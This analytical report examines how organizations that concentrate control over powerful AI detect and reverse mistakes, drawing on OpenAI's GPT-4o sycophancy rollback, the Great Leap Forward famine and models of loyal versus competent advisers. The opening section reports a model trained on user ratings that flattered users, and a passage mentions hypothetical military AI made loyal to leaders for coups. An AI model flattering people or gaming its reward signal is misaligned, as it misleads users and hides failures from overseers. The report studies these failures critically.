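# Error correction in organizations that concentrate control over powerful AI

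## What error correction is and why control over AI tests it

Error correction in an organization means learning that a decision is failing by the organization's own aims and changing it. All organizations make bad decisions, but some take longer to correct them, probably partly because of how they distribute authority. Authority is concentrated when one person or a small group decides and nobody can easily overrule or remove them. Subordinates may then hesitate to bring bad news, and the people at the top may have little need to hear it. Political scientists have studied this problem in dictatorships, scholars of corporate governance in boardrooms, and military historians in high commands. It now arises in frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models of their time, and in the states that direct AI.

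### One decision in five steps

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the AI models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of the mistake. It doesn't name who decided to release the update, but it is detailed enough to trace the decision through five steps: something happens, someone reports it, someone decides, someone notices that the decision is failing, and someone changes it.

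OpenAI changed how it trained the model. It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the handling of memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Error correction can fail even at this early stage if an event leaves no trace that anyone is in a position to see. None of the evaluations OpenAI ran before launch measured sycophancy, which was the most important thing to know about the new model.

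OpenAI has experienced staff try out each model by hand, and a few of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. But they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. As this case shows, reporting can fail even when people speak up, because a correct observation can be too vague to act on.

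A few testers were uneasy about the new model, but its evaluation scores were good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it and said a week later that this had been "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its human testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, because testers must have hunches about many models that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every hunch would release very little. Still, the decision-makers had the relevant information and gave it too little weight.

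The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early usage and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday it was clear to the company that the model was not behaving as intended. Organizations miss errors when nobody looks for them, and also when people judge the result by the same measure that misled them at the start. Users' ratings had probably helped to make the model sycophantic, and the A/B test measured ratings, among other things. If OpenAI had relied on those ratings alone after the launch, it might well have considered the update a success.

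Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes a former Microsoft executive, Mikhail Parakhin, who explains that new instructions would not have been enough because once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, the numbers that training sets. This last step fails when there is no earlier version to restore, or when the person who would have to order the change stands to lose by admitting the mistake. OpenAI had kept the old version. It also changed how it decides on launches, committing to let behavior problems block one even when the metrics look good. The company can learn whether that rule works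 only by going through the same steps again.

The whole episode took less than a week, and the circumstances were about as favorable for correcting an error as they get. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a huge number of people could see the failure, and few had reason to keep quiet about it. Most decisions inside a powerful organization have far fewer witnesses.

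### Error, abuse and disagreement

The GPT-4o launch was an error in the strict sense that it failed by the aims of the people who decided on it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. If the company's leaders had secretly wanted a flattering model in order to make lonely users dependent on it, the same launch would have been an abuse, meaning a decision made in pursuit of a bad aim, and it might have served that aim very effectively. A user who preferred the flattering model and missed it afterwards disagrees with OpenAI about what a chatbot is for, and no further evidence about the launch would settle that disagreement.

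People often argue about who may decide, and for whose ends, while appearing to argue about whether a decision was wrong. In 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI company, drew criticism for a policy that could silently degrade its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy, which looks like a company correcting an error. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski objected less to the decision itself than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make. That objection would stand even if the policy had worked perfectly.

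Abuse by one party can also cause an error by another. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, contains an invented scenario in which the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. A company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. Apex has abused its position. If the prediction was false, the president has also made an error, perhaps with excellent intentions.

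Most of that profile is about abuse, such as leaders training military AI systems to be personally loyal to them and then using those systems to stage a coup. This report focuses on error because it can occur without bad intent. Replacing a bad leader with a good one removes much of the danger of abuse but leaves the danger of error about the same, since a well-meaning leader with poor information still decides badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power does not establish catastrophe by itself; one also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The analysis includes cases in which the technology does exactly what its operators intend.

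Defining error by the decision-maker's own aims means that having bad aims doesn't count as an error. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes hypothetical AI systems trained in the 1960s, with that decade's moral defects built in, and notes that many people at the time would have seen no problem. By the definition used here, those people would have made no error. An organization can therefore be very good at correcting its errors and still do great harm, if its aims are bad or reflect the moral defects of its time. Leaders can also redescribe their aims after the fact, and it is hard to show that a decision failed if nobody wrote down its aim. OpenAI's mistake was easy to identify partly because the company had published its standard beforehand.

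### Popper on removal, Deutsch on learning

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper made the removal of leaders the central problem of politics. Restating the argument in *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), he held that thinkers from Plato to Marx were wrong to ask who should rule. He asked instead how to constitute a state "so that bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed", and his answer was a government that a majority vote can dismiss. He did not think that majorities are usually right, and he doubted that any constitution could safeguard against mistakes. The case for the vote is that it is the least bad procedure anyone has found for ending a mistake already under way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces this outlook to his view of science, in which knowledge grows through criticism.

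Popper opposed proportional representation because it tends to produce coalitions, in which no party is clearly responsible for anything and voters cannot hold one to account. He preferred something close to a two-party system, in which one party governs alone, answers for the results on election day and has to rethink its program if it loses. On this view, concentrating the right to decide can help error correction, provided that the people who hold it are easy to dismiss.

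His test has gaps. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* points out that it does not help when voters replace rulers who believe in democracy with rulers who do not. The test also concerns who holds office, not whether policies change. A government can change a failing policy without leaving office, and a new government can keep its predecessor's failing policy.

In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch (1912–1992) treated a political system as a network of communication that survives only if it can learn. Senghaas (2012), in *Practising Politics with Alert Senses*, singles out Deutsch's definition of power as "the ability to afford not to learn". A shopkeeper who ignores what customers want goes out of business, while a monopolist who does the same may carry on for years at the customers' expense. Senghaas paraphrases the definition slightly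 differently, saying that power belongs to those who believe they need not learn. The difference matters because some rulers really are safe from the results of their mistakes, while others wrongly believe they are and find out late.

Deutsch also listed six symptoms of failed learning, and several of them match steps that OpenAI went through. Less information flows between the system and the outside world, which damages reporting. Internal checks on the system's own conduct fail, so nobody notices what is going wrong. The system loses the capacity to rearrange part of itself or, in the worst case, to restructure itself altogether, and either loss blocks change. The ‌system can also lose the resources it needs to steer, and its memory. A decision can be judged a failure only against some aim, and Hoffert (1975), in *A Political Vision for the Organic Model*, quotes Deutsch as saying that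 power without some fairly fixed goal produces only "a succession of random impacts".

Deutsch's powerful person has no need to listen, but power may also prevent a leader who is eager to learn from doing so. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Power*, an entry in a dictionary of cybernetics, explains that a president needs to be well informed but often isn't, because the president's power distorts information on its way up.

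### Three features of concentrated authority

Popper was concerned with protection from removal, and Deutsch with the flow of knowledge. Both differ from the right to decide. Fully concentrated authority combines the right to decide, protection from removal, and control over what others may know. These often occur together, but an organization can have any one of them without the others.

A majority government of the kind Popper admired has little power beyond the right to decide, because voters can dismiss it and its opponents can criticize its record in public. Civil servants, by contrast, in principle carry out what ministers decide, but Popper thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to make them accountable. He also described a party leader who loses a majority in an election but stays in office with the help of a small party. That leader escapes removal without hiding anything, since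 the election result is public. In the scenario from 80,000 Hours, Apex AI has only three of the council's nine votes and cannot carry a decision alone. Within a few years, however, systems from Apex and the company it wanted to merge with draft most of the council's proposals and determine what information reaches the other members. The example is invented and shows only that such a combination of powers is conceivable.

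Each feature interferes with correction at a different point. Whoever holds the right to decide must also be the one to reverse the decision. If that person refuses, protection from removal makes them hard to replace. Control over knowledge interferes earlier, when errors need to be noticed and reported. It can also make the other safeguards useless, since a board or an electorate will not dismiss anyone for a failure it doesn't know about. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI alone could decide, and no user could remove its leaders, but it could not keep users from knowing how the model behaved, because they were talking to it.

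### What powerful AI changes

Few organizations can build the most capable models. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new one in the billions of dollars and notes that the universities behind much of the underlying research can hardly reach the state of the art. 80,000 Hours expects control to concentrate further if companies keep their best systems for internal use, and if AI replaces staff, leaving fewer people inside with a say. It adds that this might not happen, since cheaper methods could multiply the number of frontier companies and strong competition could put equally good models in many hands. If control does concentrate, Deutsch's definition matters more, because a company whose customers have no alternative can go longer without learning from its mistakes.

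Decisions also take effect quickly. OpenAI finished rolling out its update in about a day. Elections come every few years, and 80,000 Hours suggests that very rapid AI progress could leave them with little influence, because the important choices would be made between elections. Popper's remedy would still be available, but too late to affect those choices.

Some mistakes may be permanent. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on computers under its control. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled them, as Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute remarked at the time. On a larger scale, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that AI could make a concentration of power itself irreversible by helping a totalitarian regime entrench itself. Nobody has observed such a case, but it is the situation in which error correction would matter most, because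 the people who could once have undone a decision would no longer have the means.

Roetzer's remark also points to the main reason for wanting concentration. A single controller can withdraw a dangerous model. It can also keep the methods for building one secret from people who would use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Konwinski takes this danger seriously, though he argues against centralizing. A single controller can also slow down without anyone's permission, whereas ten rival companies might all prefer to go slower but still race because each expects the others to continue. Some people therefore propose a single national AI project, but the benefit depends on having no serious rival left. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the United States merges its AI efforts because it fears China, and the merged project has as much reason to hurry as the separate companies had.

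Konwinski replies that safety itself depends on error correction, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a publicly supported research commons where outside scientists can work on frontier models. His argument is strongest for noticing and reporting errors, where more independent observers help, and weaker for reversing them, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. Elements of both were useful in the GPT-4o episode, when complaints from outside users helped expose the failure and OpenAI's sole control of the model let it restore the old version within about a day.

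## How reports are distorted on the way to the top

Users of GPT-4o could post their complaints where anyone at OpenAI could read them, but leaders of large organizations usually learn the results of their decisions from subordinates, who have often heard about them from their own subordinates. A report passed up this way can be badly wrong by the time it reaches the leader, even if nobody tells an outright lie.

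### What happens at each level

A factory manager might report output to a district office, which reports to a province, which reports to a ministry. The district office decides whether the manager keeps the job, partly based on those figures. The district head depends on the province in the same way. Anyone who passes on a low figure risks inspection or dismissal, while the benefit of knowing the truth goes to the organization as a whole. So the manager counts a batch that will be finished next week, or picks the higher of two defensible estimates.

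Small overstatements compound as a report moves up through an organization. If five levels each overstate output by 10 percent, the leader receives a figure about 1.61 (1.1^5) times the true one. A government that then takes 30 percent of the reported harvest to feed its cities is taking 48 percent of the actual harvest. A leader who knew about the 10 percent could divide by 1.61 to recover the true figure, but would need to know the rate fairly exactly, because the total overstatement is 28 percent at 5 percent per level and 149 percent at 20 percent per level.

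Summaries also leave out doubt. Suppose an engineer writes ten pages concluding that a part will probably hold, under two conditions. Her manager has one page for six parts and writes that this one should hold. The director has one line per project and writes "on track". Each summary is fair, but the conditions are gone. A tester's remark that a new model "felt" slightly off would probably not make it into the first summary.

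*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) analyzes a reporting chain in which only the first person sees the facts. Each later person can conceal some or all of what they receive but cannot add to it. If one member would reveal nothing when reporting alone, or if two members have strongly opposed preferences, the person at the top learns nothing, even if everyone else is honest.

### What a shrewd leader can recover

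Leaders generally know that subordinates slant their reports, and economists have worked out how much truth a leader can still learn from them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then acts. The two want somewhat different actions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* states the model's key assumption, that the receiver cannot verify the message and the sender faces no direct penalty for lying.

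Suppose a manager knows how much money a program needs, on a scale from 0 to 100, and every value is equally likely. The minister wants to provide exactly that amount, while the manager always wants 10 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount provided and the amount they want. The manager would add 10 to any precise figure the minister believed, so the minister doesn't believe precise figures. The manager can credibly report only whether the need is below or above 30. The minister then provides 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A manager whose program needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so no manager gains by sending the wrong message. If the manager wanted only 5 more, the manager could credibly distinguish three ranges. If the manager wanted 25 more, the messages would carry no information.

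Messages therefore become vaguer as interests diverge. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that full honesty is possible when the sender and receiver want the same thing, and that no useful information gets through when their interests are directly opposed. The minister in the example loses detail but is still right on average, because the minister knows exactly how much extra the manager wants.

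Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, examined a different motive. A firm wants a worker to put effort into finding something out but cannot measure the result objectively. It can only reward the worker for reporting something close to the supervisor's own opinion, since two people who both looked carefully should reach similar answers. The worker, however, has some idea of what the supervisor thinks. A worker whose evidence points to 40, and who suspects that the supervisor believes 60, does better by reporting 50, so the report partly repeats the supervisor's opinion. This conformity comes from the firm's need to motivate effort, so it arises even if the supervisor does not enjoy flattery. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the problem tends to make decisions more centralized.

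As Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) note in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a study of China's Great Famine, the supervisor in the model allows for subordinates' conformity, so it doesn't push decisions in any particular direction. Information is lost but no one is deceived, so *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) goes too far in using this result to explain why subordinates systematically deceive executives. Both models assume a leader who knows how reports are slanted and has no wish to believe good news.

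### If deception never decreases

The mathematician Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, modeled a ruler who is fooled, and increasingly so. The ruler has a plan, such as a level of steel production for each year. Random shocks push the country off the plan, and the ruler corrects in proportion to the gap that advisers report. If v is the real gap and e is the part that the advisers conceal, the ruler sees only v − e, and the real gap changes according to

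dv = −α(v − e) dt + σ dW

where α measures how quickly orders take effect and the last term represents the shocks. A shortfall counts as negative. The advisers conceal more as the real gap widens, and by assumption they never conceal less than before.

In simulations that start with honest advisers, the gap shrinks to roughly a tenth of its original size during the first year. Then it grows again, and after 150 months it is several times larger than at the start. The ruler notices little of this growth because the concealed part of the gap grows almost as fast as the gap itself. The timing largely follows from Putkaradze's assumption that errors in advice grow a hundredfold over eight years, a rate chosen on the grounds that most democracies change leaders after eight to ten years.

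The prediction of endless decline depends on the assumption that deception never decreases. When Putkaradze let advisers quietly take back small lies while the country was close to its plan, many simulated regimes stayed stable for 40 years, although some still broke down after a series of shocks. Even without that assumption, the model supports a more modest conclusion. If advisers conceal a constant amount, the equation settles where v equals e, so the country stays short of its plan by the amount concealed while the ruler sees no gap.

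The argument that deception never decreases is that an adviser who suddenly becomes truthful has to explain why things look worse without admitting to having lied. This is plausible for an adviser who stays in one job, but less so for a successor, who can blame the old figures on the person who left. Fan and colleagues also report that in 1960, after a second year of large losses, some Chinese officials began to admit modest falls in the harvest. Deception that decreases rarely and too late fits that record better than deception that never decreases. Putkaradze's model matches the gap between official Soviet grain figures and Western estimates for 1928–1940, but this is weak support because he fitted several of its parameters to the same data.

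### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialize China and collectivize its farms. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the famine that followed.

Mao had already forced cautious colleagues to confess their mistakes and promoted enthusiastic ones. Local officials responded by competing to announce record harvests. In July 1958 Fujian province claimed a rice yield of about 24 tons per hectare, and by September Guangdong was claiming about 450. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their output that year, by between 13 percent (Jilin) and 308 percent (Shandong). Some of the people passing on false figures had been deceived themselves. Alexander's *The Great Famine* describes how the senior leader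 Chen Yun visited Henan in early 1959 and concluded that inflated reports from the communes had misled the provincial officials.

China's central leaders knew that the reported harvest figures were exaggerated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, explicitly allowed for this in estimating the harvest at 425 million tons, and he guaranteed at least 375 million. Even the lower figure was nearly twice the 200 million tons that a later recalculation found, whereas leaders in the economists' models discount exaggerated reports by the right amount. Expecting a surplus, the government cut the area sown with grain from 128 to 116 million hectares in 1959. Net grain exports that year were the highest of the 1950s and 1960s, even though the harvest fell by 15 percent.

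At a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticizing the campaign and the false reports. Mao purged him. According to *No Dissent*, a first-person account in Time, Peng's allies soon lost their posts too, and the party branded the critics "rightist opportunists". Punishing one very senior man was enough to teach thousands of officials that they could be punished for accurate reports. Fan and colleagues write that frightened local officials went on reporting high harvests and covered up the deaths.

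It is harder to establish that Beijing didn't know about the famine, because ignorance is also a convenient excuse, and the government later blamed local leaders for over-reporting. Fan and colleagues inferred what officials knew from what they did with grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. By 1959 the provinces with worse famine were selling back more. Beijing did not reduce its demands on those provinces until 1961, although it had done so for flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956. This is good evidence that provincial officials knew something Beijing was not acting on. It shows that Beijing didn't know only if we assume Beijing would otherwise have acted. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao could not risk letting peasants starve, since they were the party's base, and that he did eventually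 reverse the policies. But he may also have preferred not to find out. Meng and colleagues write that Mao and his followers were unwilling to believe local reports of low production.

False reports were only part of the cause. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as people needed to survive, so the deaths must have come from very unequal distribution. Their main explanation is how the government collected grain. It fixed each region's quota in advance, using production figures that were often two or more years old, and could not easily lower the quota after a bad harvest. The most productive regions had the largest absolute drops in output, so they gave up far too much grain. The researchers estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Inflated reports would have made it worse by raising the quotas.

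The fixed quotas did have a purpose. Before the campaign, local leaders had often under-reported their harvests to keep grain, so false reports do not always exaggerate. A quota that ignores current reports gives officials less reason to overstate or understate the harvest, but it also prevents the government from responding when an honest official reports a disaster.

### Growth statistics and flattered executives

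Autocracies also exaggerate when there is no famine. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official economic growth with the growth of night-time light in satellite images. Light tends to increase with economic activity and is hard for governments to fake. The same increase in light corresponded to more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so they would report real growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent.

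The relation between light and output could differ between countries for innocent reasons, such as what their economies produce. In an early version of the paper, Martinez (2017) tested several of these, including economic structure, urbanization and statistical capacity, and none explained the gap. The gap was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. An innocent explanation would also have to account for where the exaggeration occurs. In an interview in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he says it is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. He did not find it in areas that outsiders can check, such as international trade.

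The study cannot show at what level the exaggeration begins. A ruler may know the true figure and publish a better one, which deceives only the public. Still, it is risky to produce accurate statistics for a ruler who wants favorable ones. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* notes that the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory.

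Subordinates can also give leaders a distorted view of their own ability. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed American chief executives, other top managers and board members between 2001 and 2007 about flattery and "opinion conformity", which means telling people that you share their views. Executives with high social status, such as those with prestigious board seats or elite degrees, attracted more of both. Those who received a lot of flattery and conformity were more overconfident about their strategic judgment and less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly.

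Over twelve months, colleagues and close subordinates admitted to an average of only 3.64 compliments that slightly exaggerated the chief executive's strategic insight (Social Science Space, 2013). The true number is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit their own flattery. In *Flattery Can Lead You Nowhere*, Roberto (2012) notes that the researchers found no direct link between flattery and company performance. Flattery does its damage by making the chief executive overconfident, which delays a needed change of course. Because the evidence comes from a survey, part of this link may exist because overconfident executives attract flatterers. If the researchers are right, flattery also harms the executive who receives it. A great deal of flattery combined with a long period of poor performance raised the likelihood of dismissal by as much as 64 percent (Kellogg School of Management,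 2012).

### Channels for bad news

Autocrats know that their subordinates hide things, and many set up channels that bypass the hierarchy. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov describes how communist governments in Eastern Europe and China gathered bad news through the secret police, confidential bulletins that journalists wrote for officials, and complaints from citizens. Complaints are especially useful because people volunteer them and name specific failures. But people complain only while they expect an answer, so a government that stops responding loses this source of information. Some autocrats also tolerate a freer press. Putkaradze cites research finding that this is more common among regimes that have few natural resources and a greater need for competent government.

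These channels are weakest where they pass through the officials they are supposed to expose. In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen compared a Chinese monitoring agency's internal communications to higher officials with complaints that citizens had posted online. The agency systematically left out corruption complaints that implicated lower-level officials or people connected to them through patronage. Because these omissions were enough to hide the wrongdoing, the agency rarely needed to falsify anything. The higher officials could have read the complaints online, but they relied on the agency's summary.

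By the time of the famine, China's leaders had lost most of their alternatives to official reports. The government had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and the press was celebrating record harvests. Local officials staged the leaders' inspection tours of the countryside. According to Fan and colleagues, the head of the statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them later. A few reports of grain shortages did reach Beijing in 1959. The central government told local officials to deal with the problem themselves, and several months later they replied that it was under control, although it had become worse.

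China's leaders finally got accurate information by bypassing their officials. After news of mass deaths in the Xinyang area of Henan reached Mao in October 1960, he sent colleagues to investigate different regions and asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province in early 1961 and came back convinced that the harvest figures were false and the famine was widespread. The government then reversed most of its policies, but Fan and colleagues estimate that about fifteen million people had already died.

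## Why leaders choose loyal advisers over competent ones

Mao eventually learned about the famine from people he trusted personally, including his bodyguards. A leader who keeps getting bad information could also appoint more competent advisers, but many leaders appoint less competent ones. One reason is that an adviser who can tell when the leader is in danger can also benefit from hiding it. A security chief who discovers a plot can report it or stay silent and expect the plotters to be grateful. A chief who would never have noticed the plot doesn't have that second option. Leaders therefore face a loyalty-competence trade-off, a choice between advisers who judge well and advisers who are unlikely to betray them.

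### Choosing one adviser

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled why leaders choose loyal advisers over competent ones in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). One of them, in the Moscow Times article *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), describes it as a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. Their *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) develops a more general version and uses it to explain "degenerate autocracy", their term for a regime that is both repressive and badly advised.

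The leader first chooses an adviser of accuracy θ, which ranges from 1/2 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right). With probability q, the leader is vulnerable to a challenger. The adviser sees a signal of danger or safety, which is correct with probability θ, and learns the reward R that the challenger would pay for help. The adviser then reports the signal, truthfully or falsely. Finally, the leader picks a safe policy, which costs C, or a risky one, which costs nothing. The leader loses power only by choosing the risky policy while vulnerable.

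If the leader survives, an honest adviser gets a wage w and a dishonest one gets a punishment π. The model assumes that whoever wins finds out afterwards what signal the adviser saw. An adviser who sees safety has no reason to lie, because a false alarm earns nothing. An adviser who sees danger will hide it if

R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] (w + π)

The fraction in square brackets is the odds that the warning is a false alarm. These odds matter because, when the alarm is false, the leader stays in power and punishes the adviser who hid it.

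Suppose the chance of danger is 30 percent. An adviser who is right 90 percent of the time and sees a warning can be 79 percent sure that the leader is vulnerable (0.27 / 0.34). An adviser who is right 60 percent of the time can be only 39 percent sure (0.18 / 0.46), so betrayal is much riskier for that adviser. If the punishment is as large as the wage, the better adviser will betray the leader for anything above about 1.5 times the wage, while the worse one needs more than 4 times. But the worse adviser misses 40 percent of real dangers, compared with 10 percent for the better one.

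The balance depends on how much challengers usually offer. The table adds an even more accurate adviser. Its figures are calculated assuming that offers average one wage, with many small offers and a few large ones (an exponential distribution).

| Accuracy | Certainty after a warning | Smallest tempting reward, in wages | Chance that the leader falls | Chance of a needless safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
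| 0.95 | 89% | 1.25 | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 79% | 1.52 | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.60 | 39% | 4.11 | 12.3% | 27.5% |

The most accurate adviser is the easiest to tempt into betrayal, so he is not the safest. The least accurate rarely betrays but misses so much that no leader in this example would want him. The choice between the other two depends on the stakes, meaning how much worse it is to lose power than to keep it. If the stakes are 4 times the loss from the safe policy, the leader prefers the adviser with accuracy 0.95. If they are 6 times that loss, the leader trades some accuracy for loyalty and prefers the one with 0.90. Egorov and Sonin prove in general that higher stakes lead to less competent advisers, as long as advice is worth having. In this example, once the stakes exceed about 8 times the loss from the safe policy, the leader does best to play safe every time and hire nobody.

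The example also raises a problem for the larger theory. Egorov and Sonin write that choosing less competent subordinates ultimately makes a fatal mistake more likely. But a leader in the model accepts a worse adviser only because doing so lowers the leader's risk of being overthrown, in this example from 9.7 to 8.9 percent. Wrong policies become more common overall, from about 12 to 14 percent, but the additional ones are needless precautions. To explain reckless decisions, Egorov and Sonin argue that leaders also consult these advisers on questions where betrayal isn't possible, and that the advisers' bad judgment does harm there. That argument seems plausible, but it is outside the formal model, so the mathematics doesn't establish it.

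A leader can ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence by appointing a council. When two advisers receive separate signals, betrayal is less attractive because each has to worry that the other will tell the truth. The leader can then appoint more accurate advisers, but will still choose less accurate ones as the stakes rise.

### How repression raises the stakes

After each power struggle in the model, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. Execution makes the winner somewhat safer, because a challenger in the next period is then possible rather than certain. It also gives the winner a permanent reputation for executing rivals. Anyone who later overthrows such a leader will normally execute them, since a survivor might return to power and execute the new leader. A leader who has executed one rival therefore does not add to this risk by executing the next. Because losing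 power would now normally mean death, the leader chooses less accurate advisers.

Peaceful competition is sometimes possible too. If everyone expects a leader who spares defeated rivals to be spared in turn, leaders can lose office, survive and even return. Egorov and Sonin point out that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held office more than once. Such leaders have less to fear and can risk choosing better advisers. But wherever a peaceful equilibrium exists, a repressive one does too, because a leader who expects to be executed regardless gains nothing by showing mercy. Outside the peaceful equilibrium, more effective repression leads leaders to choose worse advisers.

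Egorov and Sonin describe a vicious cycle in which repression and bad advice reinforce each other, and they expect a dictator whose power is waning to replace able subordinates with loyal ones. But in their model, most of this happens in one step. Once either side has a history of executions, the leader chooses the same lower level of accuracy in every later struggle, however many executions follow. The model can explain why a repressive regime stays badly advised, but a gradual decline over decades needs another cause, such as the leader becoming harder to contradict with age.

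### The invasion of Ukraine

When Russia massed troops near Ukraine before February 2022, many analysts thought President Vladimir Putin was bluffing, because a war would be so damaging to both sides. He invaded anyway. The war became the bloodiest between states in decades, and almost a million Russians left the country in its first two years. Egorov and Sonin argue that Putin had surrounded himself with people who could not or would not tell him how badly the war was likely to go. *How Autocracies Unravel*, a Kellogg Insight article on their research, says a few people close to Putin "acted like yes-men".

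Putin's appointments are the best-documented part of this account. Over about 25 years in power, he increasingly relied on old personal connections instead of professional officials. He gave senior government posts to low-ranking security officers and to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Repression also increased. *The Putin Myth*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes a regime that has relied less on persuasion and more on fear since 2012.

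Putin's motive for preferring old associates is an inference. He may have feared what would happen to him if he lost power, but he may also have simply liked or trusted them. The claim that abler advisers would have prevented the invasion is also an inference. Egorov and Sonin themselves call the evidence of a botched decision process anecdotal, and much of what they cite is press reporting.

Egorov and Sonin cite research finding that Putin ignored public and private advice from military and foreign affairs experts unless it fully supported the invasion. This fits their model badly, because in the model the leader always follows the adviser, since otherwise there would be no point in hiring one. If experts were warning Putin, competent advice was available and he rejected it. Egorov and Sonin could reply that he trusted only his inner circle, which he had chosen for loyalty. But putting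 more competent advisers in that circle might not have helped if he would have dismissed their warnings too.

There are also rival explanations for Putin's invasion of Ukraine. In Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Professor Takes a Deep Dive Into Elected Autocrats*, the political scientist Aleksandar Matovski argues that Putin invaded because his popularity was falling ahead of the 2024 election and he needed to restore his strongman appeal. A leader with that motive might gamble on a war despite good advice. In *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, Sonin (2024) says that no single model can explain the war and that it would not have happened without Russia's imperial tradition.

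Egorov and Sonin (2023) released the first version of their paper after Russia invaded Ukraine, so they were explaining a known disaster. The other cases they list, such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, are disasters too. A fair test would also include leaders who had loyal but mediocre inner circles and avoided catastrophe. Democracies can also make bad decisions of this kind. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that the United States, a functioning democracy, dramatically underestimated the costs of civil war and reconstruction when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

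### Whom Chinese leaders promote

Records of officials' careers allow a more systematic test of the trade-off, and most of the empirical studies of it that Egorov and Sonin cite use Chinese records. Bai and Zhou (2019), in *Mao's last revolution*, studied members of the Communist Party's Central Committee between 1945 and 1982. They conclude that Mao purged competent members during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976) and replaced them with mediocre ones. They argue that able subordinates were worth less to him because the new regime had become secure. This supports the trade-off but differs from the account of a leader who grows increasingly afraid.

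Bai and Zhou also found that capable young members were especially likely to lose their positions, possibly because they could hope to work for Mao's successor and so put less effort into loyalty. Zakharov (2016) modeled this kind of motive in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*. In his model, an able subordinate has other prospects, while a mediocre one depends entirely on the current leader.

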